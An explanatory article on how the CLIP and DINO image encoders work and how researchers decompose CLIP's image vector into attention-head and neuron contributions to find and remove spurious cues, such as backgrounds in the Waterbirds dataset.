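# Interpreting vision transformer encoders such as CLIP and DINO, and removing attention heads that carry spurious correlations

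## What CLIP, DINO and spurious correlations are

CLIP and DINO are image encoders, neural networks that turn a picture into a vector, which is an ordered list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. They are trained to give pictures with similar content similar vectors, and other programs work from the vector instead of the pixels. A photo search compares vectors, a classifier sorts them into categories, and a chatbot that accepts images takes vectors as input alongside the user's question. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021. Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta, and the French institute Inria published DINO the same year.

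An encoder learns whatever cues were useful during training, including ones its users don't want it to rely on. If most training photographs of gulls also show the sea, the encoder learns to use the sea as evidence for "gull", and a gull in a car park may be misclassified as a pigeon. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of the network that carry such cues and sometimes remove them. The most important parts here are the attention heads, and understanding what they are requires following an image through the network.

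### One image through a vision transformer

The transformer is a neural network design introduced in 2017 for machine translation. It processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, that each represent a word or part of a word. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that nearly the same design works on photographs if they are cut into squares and each square is treated as a word, provided the training set is large. Their vision transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks, the older design for images, when trained on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, the field's standard dataset. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or outperformed convolutional networks.

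An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, ViT-L/14, a model size often used in work on CLIP (L stands for Large, 14 for the patch width), divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 588 numbers. The network multiplies these by a matrix of learned weights to get a patch token of 1,024 numbers. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position, so that a blue patch at the top of the image can be distinguished from a blue patch at the bottom. The sequence also includes a class token, which belongs to no patch, starts out the same for every image, and collects information from the other tokens.

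The 257 tokens then pass through 24 layers. Each layer begins with attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. In ViT-L/14, sixteen attention heads do this in parallel. For a given token, a head computes one weight for every token in the image, and the weights add up to one. It then transforms the tokens' vectors with the head's own matrix and mixes them in those proportions. In a picture of a duck on a pond, one head might place 0.7 of the class token's weight on the patches around the duck's bill, while another places most of it on the water. The weights determine which tokens a head copies from, and the matrix determines which information it copies; it may let through colour and suppress shape, or the reverse.

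After attention comes a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each token separately. Neither step overwrites what was there before. If z stands for the tokens as they enter a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling before each step, the layer computes

z′ = z + attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

This running sum is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. At the end, the network keeps only the class token as its representation of the image. Because that vector is a sum, researchers can separate out each head's contribution. They label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L22.H8 is head 8 in layer 22, the second-to-last layer.

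### CLIP: learning from captions

Training determines what the network's final vector records, and CLIP and DINO are trained differently. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per search term.

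Radford and colleagues first trained the network to write out each image's caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a crude baseline that predicted only which words occur in the text. Training the baseline to match images with texts instead made it another four times as efficient, so they adopted matching. In each training step, the two encoders turn a batch of N image-text pairs into vectors, and CLIP compares every image with every text, N² combinations in all. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N matching pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, or more than a billion combinations per step.

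Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with three texts, the first of which is its own caption. The procedure divides each similarity by a temperature (0.07 at the start of training), takes the exponential of each result, and divides by the total. This gives probabilities of about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. The loss is minus the logarithm of the right caption's probability. The same calculation compares each text with all the images to give a second loss, and training lowers both losses together.

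The result is a joint space in which images and sentences have vectors of the same length, so they can be compared directly. On the image side, a single matrix maps the class token into that space. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) analyzes a ViT-L version of CLIP whose joint space is 768-dimensional.

CLIP needs little extra work to do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images without further training on labelled examples. To separate waterbirds from landbirds, one encodes a short description of each class, encodes the photograph, and picks the description with the higher similarity. Adding a class requires only a new description. The wording matters, since a bare "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised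 accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 such templates added another 3.5. With these templates, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP did poorly at counting objects and recognising traffic signs. On most datasets, the zero-shot classifier also scored 10 to 25 points below one trained with labels on the same CLIP vectors, so the vectors contain useful information that comparison with class descriptions misses.

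CLIP is now a family of models. Gandelsman and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open version trained on the LAION-2B dataset of captioned images, and their ViT-L/14 scores 75.25% on ImageNet. Newer models in the family keep the two encoders and the joint space. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) extends the scheme to video and to long texts in many languages, and compares the resulting model with 13 other open encoders. On a new test of small details in large photographs, all of them scored within ten points of chance when given the full image.

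### DINO: learning without text

DINO is trained without captions or labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) used two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher, and trained the student to match the teacher's output when the two were given different crops of the same image. They cut two large crops from each image, which typically cover more than half of it, and several small ones that cover less than half. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. For the duck on the pond, the student may receive a scrap of wing and have to match the teacher's output for most of the scene. It can do this only if its vector for the scrap reflects what kind of picture the scrap came from.

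The teacher has no knowledge of its own at the start. After every step its weights move a little towards the student's, according to

teacher ← λ · teacher + (1 − λ) · student,

with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 in the course of training. The teacher is thus a slow average of past students, and Caron and colleagues found that it outperformed the current student throughout. When they simply copied the student's weights into the teacher at each step, training failed.

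Both networks could agree perfectly without learning anything by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. Two adjustments to the teacher's output were together enough to prevent this. Centring subtracts a running average so that no single entry can dominate for all images. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between entries so that they cannot all become equal. Both are needed because each alone would encourage the failure that the other prevents.

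DINO has no text encoder, so it cannot classify images from text prompts and needs a classifier on top of its output vectors. The simplest method is to store the vectors of labelled images and label each new image by a vote among the 20 nearest. A small DINO model reached 78.3% on ImageNet with this method, and a larger one reached 80.1% with a simple trained classifier. Surprisingly, the attention heads in the last layer have weights at the class token that trace the outlines of objects, although the network was never shown an outline. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, reports that masks made from these weights overlap with the true objects at 45.9%, against 27.3% for a vision transformer trained with labels.

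Meta has since built two successors to DINO. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the first DINO had 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from one million images, while DINOv2 had a billion parameters and learned from 142 million. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, then used the large model to train a series of smaller ones, which beat OpenCLIP on most of their benchmarks. DINOv3 has seven billion parameters and, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), learned from 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Its main novelty is Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patch tokens from degrading during very long training. Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*, also describes a way to align the finished model with text, which makes the DINO family somewhat less distinct from CLIP. Researchers still compare newer methods with DINOv3.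 *CODI* (2026), for instance, reports a gain of 2.9 points over Gram anchoring in dividing images into regions, though for a small model.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Neither CLIP's training nor DINO's marks which part of a picture is the subject. CLIP matches a caption that mentions a duck to the whole photograph, including the pond. In DINO, a crop showing only water has to match the teacher's output, just as a crop of feathers does. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP by assigning a label to every location in an image, and the resulting regions overlapped with the correct ones by only 16.4%. They concluded that such models easily confuse foreground and background, which makes them prone to spurious correlations.

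A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a class that holds in most of the data but does not define the class. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of cows and camels. Photos mostly show cows on pasture and camels in deserts, so sand predicts "camel" quite well, but it gives the wrong answer for a cow on a beach.

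Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, using the exact outlines it provides, and pasted them onto backgrounds from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. In the 5,794 test images, half the birds in each class appear on water and half on land.

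Average accuracy is a poor guide here, as an invented example shows. Two classifiers label 1,000 photographs with the same 95-to-5 split. The first ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water. The second classifies by the bird and gets one in ten wrong, whatever the background.

| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 760 | 760 (100%) | 684 (90%) |
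| Landbird on water | 40 | 0 (0%) | 36 (90%) |
| Waterbird on water | 190 | 190 (100%) | 171 (90%) |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 (0%) | 9 (90%) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

The background-only classifier has the highest average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the lowest-scoring group, reveals its flaw. The invented set has only ten waterbirds on land, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. To avoid this problem, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set, then weighted their average by the group proportions of the training set. Without that weighting, the background-only classifier would score 50% on the balanced test images instead of 95%, so averages from different studies are comparable only if they use the same weighting.

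Real networks show the same pattern in milder form. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard training, and it reached an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. When they stopped training early, the average fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. The effect also appears in pictures that aren't cut-and-paste composites. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few blond people were men, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. To fix this, they trained for the worst group directly, which, with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. This method requires knowing the background of every training image and training the model again.

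Zero-shot classification with CLIP involves no training on Waterbirds. Gandelsman and colleagues still measured a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% for ViT-L/14, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The 95-to-5 split cannot be the cause, so CLIP must have learned the association from its training on captioned images.

### Ablation, probes and sparse autoencoders

Mean-ablation measures how much one component of a network matters. It replaces the component's output with its average over many images, so that the output no longer varies from image to image, and measures how far accuracy drops. The average keeps the sum of the components' outputs plausible, whereas replacing an output with zero can push the sum to values the rest of the model doesn't normally receive. Gandelsman and colleagues replace only a component's direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the final vector. Later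 layers still receive the original output, so the component's indirect effect, its influence through those layers, remains.

A linear probe tests what information can be read from a vector. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the vector by whether the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the encoder. Darbinyan and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of three encoders, including DINOv2, and found that both the type of bird and the background were easy to read. For a ResNet-50, a probe trained on the skewed Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, while probes trained on about as many images with balanced backgrounds averaged 82.9%. The vectors therefore already contained the information about the bird, and much of the first probe's error came from its reliance on the background. A probe's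 success does not prove that the encoder, or any program that uses its output, makes use of the information the probe reads.

Trying to remove the background by deleting a few entries of the vector helped for the ResNet-50 but made matters worse for DINOv2, probably because, as Darbinyan and colleagues suggest, DINOv2's entries mix bird and background. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such mixtures: a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned set of perhaps tens of thousands. It is trained to rebuild the original vector closely while using few directions at a time, though the rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The directions have no labels, so someone has to look at the images that activate a direction strongly and judge what they have in common.

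The task is to find out what each part of the encoder contributes to the image vector, change the parts that carry the misleading cue, and check group by group whether errors have fallen and whether anything else has got worse.

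## Splitting the CLIP image vector into contributions of attention heads

CLIP's image vector is a sum, so anyone with access to the model's internals can list its terms and compare them. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues broke the sum down to single heads and single patches. The algebra is simple and holds for every image, but it is less clear how much the decomposition explains, because the terms cover only direct effects, and an early component may affect the vector mainly through later ones.

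### From layers to heads to patches

Let z⁰ be the class token as it enters the first layer, a(l) what attention in layer l adds to it, and m(l) what the MLP in that layer adds. At the end of the network, the class token is z⁰ plus all the a(l) and all the m(l). CLIP multiplies this total by its projection matrix P. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

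image vector = P·z⁰ + Σₗ P·a(l) + Σₗ P·m(l).

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, so this gives 1 + 24 + 24 = 49 terms. Each term is a vector of 768 numbers in the joint space, and one can compare it with a sentence in the same way as the whole image vector.

The attention terms split further, by head and by token. Let W be a head's matrix and α the attention weight that the class token gives to a token. Token i then contributes, through head h of layer l,

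x(i,l,h) = α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · z(i,l),

where z(i,l) is the token as it enters the layer. Adding x over all heads and tokens gives back a(l). The last step projects every piece separately:

c(i,l,h) = P · x(i,l,h).

This is the basic unit of the decomposition. ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of them for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In practice one adds them up along some of the indices:

c_head(l,h) = Σᵢ c(i,l,h), which gives 384 vectors, one per head;

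c_token(i) = Σₗ,ₕ c(i,l,h), which gives 257 vectors, one per token.

The dot product of the image vector with a text vector splits in the same way, into one number per term. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image vector, but that length is the same for every text, so it doesn't change which class scores highest.

In an invented example, the duck on the pond scores 0.05 higher for "waterbird" than for "landbird". One head contributes 0.04 of this margin, 0.03 from patches of water and 0.01 from patches of duck. A second head contributes −0.01, and everything else together contributes 0.02. The split shows that more than half of the margin comes from the pond, even though the classifier gives the right answer.

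One complication is the rescaling step, called layer normalisation. It subtracts from a vector the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. OpenCLIP does this to the class token just before the projection. Since μ and σ depend on the whole sum, no term has a normalised value of its own. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network, record μ and σ, and treat them as constants. The step then has the form A·x − B, with

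A = γ/√(σ² + ε) and B = μγ/√(σ² + ε) − β,

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They fold A into P and spread B evenly over all the c(i,l,h). The even split is a convention, since any other would give the same total. The terms now add up to the vector that the encoder actually produces, but A and B belong to that one image. If a head had really produced something else, μ and σ would have shifted too, and the decomposition leaves that out. Another normalisation, at the entrance to each layer, only changes the formula for x, where the normalised token takes the place of z(i,l).

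### Which terms matter

Most of the 98,688 terms mattered little for recognising objects. In three OpenCLIP models, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced groups of direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation) and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives their 2023 results in percent. "Class token" refers to what the heads copy from the class token itself rather than from the patches.

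| Model | Nothing ablated | All MLPs | Class token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell sharply. They limited the rest of their analysis to these four, which in ViT-L/14 are layers 20 to 23 and contain 64 heads. Excluding the class token's own position leaves 64 heads × 256 image patches = 16,384 terms, about a sixth of the total.

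A large term can be replaced with its average with little loss of accuracy if it barely varies between images. The MLPs' direct contributions are nearly the same for every image, so replacing them changes little, whatever their size. The result also depends on the task. A component whose output followed only the time of day would look unimportant on ImageNet, where the task is to name objects, but could matter for sorting photographs by light.

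### Heatmaps from the patch terms

The vectors c_token(i) show which parts of an image raise its similarity to a given text. Gandelsman and colleagues take the dot product of each patch's vector with the text vector and arrange the results in a grid, 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14. They then subtract the average grid over all ImageNet class descriptions to remove patches that score high regardless of the text. Subtracting one text's grid from another's shows which regions match one text more than the other, for instance "waterbird" more than "landbird".

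The heatmaps were tested against hand-drawn object masks for 4,276 ImageNet images. Every patch above a threshold was labelled "object" and the rest "background". The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that at least one of them covers, averaged over the regions. The decomposition scored 54.50% without any training on outlines, against 47.47% for the next-best method. Attention weights alone, which show where the heads copy from, scored 43.83%, so it helps to know what the heads copy as well.

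One can also draw a heatmap for a single head. For a photograph that includes the Eiffel Tower, head L22.H13 made a large contribution in the direction of a caption about Paris, and this contribution came from the patches that show the tower.

A heatmap shows the position from which the late heads copied information, but the decomposition doesn't guarantee that the object is there. By layer 20, the tokens have exchanged information in twenty rounds of attention, so the token at a patch of sky may contain information about the bird below it. In most photographs the heatmap probably does show where the object is, as the segmentation scores suggest.

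### Influence through later layers

The main objection to the method is that it ignores indirect effects. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 marks certain patches as feathers, and a head in layer 22 copies that information to the class token. The decomposition attributes the whole contribution to the head. This bias against MLPs is built into the method, because only the class token reaches the output. Anything an MLP writes into the 256 patch tokens counts as indirect by definition, however much the later heads use it. Gandelsman and colleagues named this as a limitation of their own analysis.

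How serious this is depends on the purpose. Direct effects show which heads add the information that identifies a duck to the image vector, but not how CLIP recognises the duck. They are more useful for removing the background from the image vector. The classifier uses only the final vector, so removing the terms that add background information works regardless of where the network computed that information. But the background can also affect a head that seems to encode only birds, for example by changing which patches it attends to, and deleting the "background" terms doesn't remove that influence.

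Ablating a component inside the running network and letting the later layers respond measures the component's total effect. But later components often compensate for a missing one, a behaviour that researchers have described in language models and call self-repair. Ablation can therefore make a component seem unimportant even when it normally contributes a lot.

### Neurons and the heads that copy from them

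Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, proposed a measure between the two. A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. When neuron n has activation p(i) at token i, it adds p(i)·w(n) to that token, where w(n) is a fixed vector of weights. They follow this addition through every later attention head to the output and ignore all other routes:

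second-order effect of n = Σ p(i) · α(i,l′,h) × P · W(l′,h) · w(n),

summed over later layers l′, heads h and tokens i. The factor before the × sign is a number that changes with the image. The factor after it is a vector that depends only on the network's weights and lies in the joint space.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B/32, using averages from about 5,000 ImageNet training images. ImageNet accuracy was 29.6% when they mean-ablated the second-order effects of all layer-9 neurons, and 52.3% when they mean-ablated the same neurons inside the running network. They attribute the difference to self-repair. Only the 52.3% shows how well the network performs when these neurons stop varying. The 29.6% comes from subtracting the second-order effects from the image vector while holding everything else fixed, so it shows how much information these effects carry but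 overstates how much the network depends on them.

The neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects in that model, layers 9 to 11. The late MLPs appeared negligible when only direct effects were counted, but they supply much of what the late heads add to the output. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Its effect pointed in nearly the same direction every time, so replacing it with a single direction, scaled for each image, barely reduced accuracy. For layer 9, the main direction explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, but only 11.0% of the variance in the effects measured by ablation inside the network.

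Since these directions lie in the joint space, Gandelsman and colleagues could write each one as a weighted sum of text vectors. With 128 descriptions per neuron, they came close to the original accuracy. Many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things; one pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". These overlaps are a different kind of spurious cue from the water behind a waterbird, and they can be used to fool CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues collected words that the relevant neurons linked to a wrong class, had a language model write scene descriptions from them, and gave the descriptions to an image generator. CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated dog pictures for deer. The same procedure fooled it 6.3 times when it used effects measured inside the network, and 0.3 times when it used random neurons. For four other pairs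 of classes, the success rate was only 5 to 8 in 100, so the neuron descriptions are informative but far from reliable for creating attacks.

Heatmaps built from the 200 neurons closest to a class name scored 59.0% mIoU, compared with 58.1% for the head-based heatmaps. The neuron heatmaps covered more of the object, while the head-based ones tended to highlight its distinctive parts.

The formula still treats the attention weights as fixed. If a neuron makes a later head attend to the water instead of the bill, the formula doesn't count that effect. It also omits paths from one neuron to another. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and spread over more layers. That run used a tenth of the validation images and took five days on one data-centre processor.

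### Neuron-head pairs in the convolutional CLIP models

OpenAI also released CLIP models with a ResNet as the image encoder. These have residual connections too, but after each addition a ReLU function sets all negative numbers to zero. The ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs, so the output can't be written as a sum of separate terms from each layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore decomposes only the last step, in which a single attention layer turns the output of the last convolutional block into the image vector. This step is additive, so the vector can be split into a contribution for every pair of a neuron in the last block and a head in the attention layer.

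Replacing each neuron-head pair's contribution with one direction, scaled for the image, left the ImageNet accuracy of RN50x16 unchanged at 70.7%. Using one direction per neuron gave 66.9%, and using four gave 70.0%. This comparison favours the pairs, because each neuron is paired with several dozen heads and so gets several dozen directions in total. The sparsity results are more informative. Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and mean-ablating the rest lowered accuracy by only about 5%, and keeping the top 10% of pairs worked far better than keeping the top 10% of neurons.

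Some neuron-head pairs respond to a narrower concept than the neuron does alone. One neuron was most active on butterflies in general, while its pairing with head 21 was most active on clothing with butterflies. Many pairs were still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to segment images and improved mIoU by 15% relative to earlier training-free methods for these models. The analysis excludes everything before the last block, so it reveals little about indirect effects.

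### Circuits

Other researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that are responsible for a particular behaviour. Much of this work on CLIP concerns typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP classifies the object by the word.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads that carry written text to the class token. They trained linear probes on the class token after every layer of several OpenCLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared fairly suddenly in the second half of the network. They then pasted words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by the share of their attention that went to that strip. Working down the ranking, they switched off each head whose removal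 improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by a percentage point.

Hufe and colleagues did this inside the running network, setting each selected head's contribution to the class token to zero so that all later layers received the altered token. They removed at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on the attacked version of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on the normal version fell by less than 1%. On other ordinary datasets the loss was usually within 1% and reached at most 1.74%, for ViT-L on aircraft. They also varied how much of their attention the selected heads placed on the image patches, and the attacks grew stronger or weaker accordingly. For at least one cue, then, removing heads works when later layers can respond to the change. These heads are in the later half of the network, which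 roughly matches the direct-effect results.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, studied connections instead of heads. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to a later component. For each class, they took 128 ImageNet photographs and paired each with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. One edge at a time, they replaced the value it carried with its value from the object-free copy. If the class score barely changed, they removed the edge permanently.

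In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on images of the target class. The best competing method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many. Circuits for related classes, such as two corgi breeds or revolvers and rifles, shared more edges. But two searches for the same class, on different samples of its images, gave circuits with an overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of only 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has several interchangeable routes, but an unstable search would produce the same pattern.

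To defend against typographic attacks, they used the circuits to locate the signal of the written word and subtract it. The success rate of attacks with large text on OpenCLIP fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Defending against text around the edge of the picture reduced clean accuracy more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Interventions in early layers already helped, which one would not have expected from direct effects. This is compatible with the late jump in Hufe and colleagues' probes if information about the word is first in the patch tokens and reaches the class token later.

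The class circuits don't help much with the waterbird problem as they stand. Both pictures in a pair have the same background, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value in both, and the search discards it. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects. Tracing the background information through the model would require pairs that show the same bird against different backgrounds.

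The remaining studies replace the MLPs with networks that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its many learned features at a time. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that reconstructs each MLP's output as a sum over features from that layer and all earlier ones, which shows how much each layer contributed. In CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, the reconstructions typically captured 89 to 95% of the variance. At the patch tokens, each layer's output came mostly from its own features. At the class token, it came from features in many layers, although keeping the four most important of the twelve source layers was enough to recover the original accuracy. These scores measure contributions to an MLP's output, so they don't rank the layers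 by their contribution to the whole image vector. The transcoders work best in the later layers, or when they handle only the class token, because errors in one layer feed into the next.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how an encoder recognises icons for abstract ideas, such as a flaming face for "angry". They trained transcoders for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and for DINOv2, started from the score for the right word, and passed credit backwards from each feature to the earlier features that had raised it. In OpenCLIP, most of the credit went to the early and middle layers, with peaks at layers 0–1 and 4–5 and a steep fall after layer 6. They then tested whether the features on the strongest paths matter by adding noise to them. At one of the higher noise levels, adding noise to features that together held half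 of the credit cut the probability of the right word about sevenfold, while adding it to randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

This result is compatible with the finding that only the last four attention layers matter, because the two methods measure different things. Direct effects measure only what each component itself writes to the class token, not what it contributes through later components. Ding and colleagues' method traces credit backward and counts the same credit again at each layer, so the layer totals are not shares of a whole. Their features also come only from MLPs, so an attention head can't appear in the circuit as a separate component. Icons are also much simpler than photographs, with hardly any background to mislead the encoder.

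## Describing in words what each CLIP head responds to

Each head's contribution to the image vector lies in the joint image-text space, so we can search for the sentences that best match how it changes from one image to the next. Gandelsman and colleagues published an algorithm for this search, TextSpan, together with the decomposition. They found some heads that respond mostly to colour, number, letters or place, and others whose matching texts have nothing obvious in common.

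### TextSpan step by step

TextSpan takes one head, a large set of images and a pool of candidate texts. The image encoder supplies the head's contribution to each image vector, and the text encoder supplies a vector for each candidate. TextSpan first discards any part of a text vector that lies outside the space the head's outputs span, since the head can't write anything there. It then repeats four steps:

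1. Take the dot product of every text vector with the head's output for every image.
2. For each text, compute the variance of these numbers across the images.
3. Keep the text with the highest variance.
4. Remove the chosen text's direction from all the outputs and all the remaining texts.

If r is the vector of the chosen text, step 4 replaces each vector c with c − (c·r / r·r) r. The result is orthogonal to r, so the next text has to account for variation that r doesn't explain. The algorithm uses the variance rather than the average because a head that adds the same vector to every image doesn't distinguish between images, however well some text matches that vector.

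In an invented example with two dimensions instead of 768, a head's outputs for four images, minus their mean, are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three texts.

| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector without "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 4.5 | | |
| "warm colours" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| "outdoors" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

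The dot products of "red" with the four outputs are 3, −3, 0 and 0, and their variance is (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5. This is the highest variance, so TextSpan picks "red" first. Removing the "red" direction turns the first two outputs into (0, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged. It also leaves only (0, 0.6) of "warm colours", which scored well in the first round mainly because it overlaps with "red". TextSpan doesn't rescale this remnant to its original length, so it picks "outdoors" second. With rescaling, "warm colours" would tie with "outdoors" at 0.5, although "red" already covers most of its meaning.

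The total variance of the outputs is 5, of which "red" explains 90% and "outdoors" the remaining 10%. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance exactly, but it doesn't provide text descriptions of them. TextSpan considers only directions that correspond to a text. No exact formula gives the best set of these directions, so TextSpan picks one text at a time.

### What the late heads of ViT-L/14 respond to

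Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan with 3,498 candidate texts on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. The table lists a few heads with some of the first five texts that TextSpan chose for each.

| Head | Apparent role | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
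| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", and the same for F, D, T and X |
| L21.H11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22.H2 | Type of place | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" |
| L22.H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| L22.H7 | Season | "Crisp autumn leaves", "Serene winter wonderland" |
| L21.H6 | None apparent | "Urban street fashion", "thrilling motorsport race" |

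More than one head usually responds to a given property. L21.H9 and L22.H10 also respond to colours, and L21.H0 combines colours with black-and-white and sepia photographs. Several heads, including L21.H1 and L22.H13, respond to geography, and others respond to the type of scene. Removing the background from the image vector therefore means dealing with a group of heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also reports heads in CLIP's late layers that respond to letters.

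Many of the lists mix unrelated texts, especially in layer 20. The texts for L20.H3 include a photo from Spain, one from Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and "A breeze". Those for L21.H4 include dogs, a bridge, the letter R and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack a text for its role, or that the role may appear only when several heads are considered together. The explanation matters for editing, because a better text pool would solve the problem of a missing text, but no label for a single head would be right if the role appears only across several heads.

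Gandelsman and colleagues checked the texts by looking at examples. They retrieved the ImageNet images for which a head's output was most similar to one of its top texts, and in most cases the images fitted the text. They also drew heatmaps for single directions of a head. In the shape head, the patches that contributed to "isosceles triangle" were the ones that showed triangles.

### Searching for images by one property

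Heads with a clear role can be used for a more selective kind of image search. An ordinary search compares whole image vectors, so a photo of a panda brings up other pandas. To search by one property, Gandelsman and colleagues compare only one head's contributions:

similarity(I, I′) = c_head(I) · c_head(I′).

When images were compared by a colour head's representation, the nearest neighbours of a black-and-white object were other black-and-white objects, regardless of what the objects were. The counting head's representation matched a picture of two objects with other pictures of two objects.

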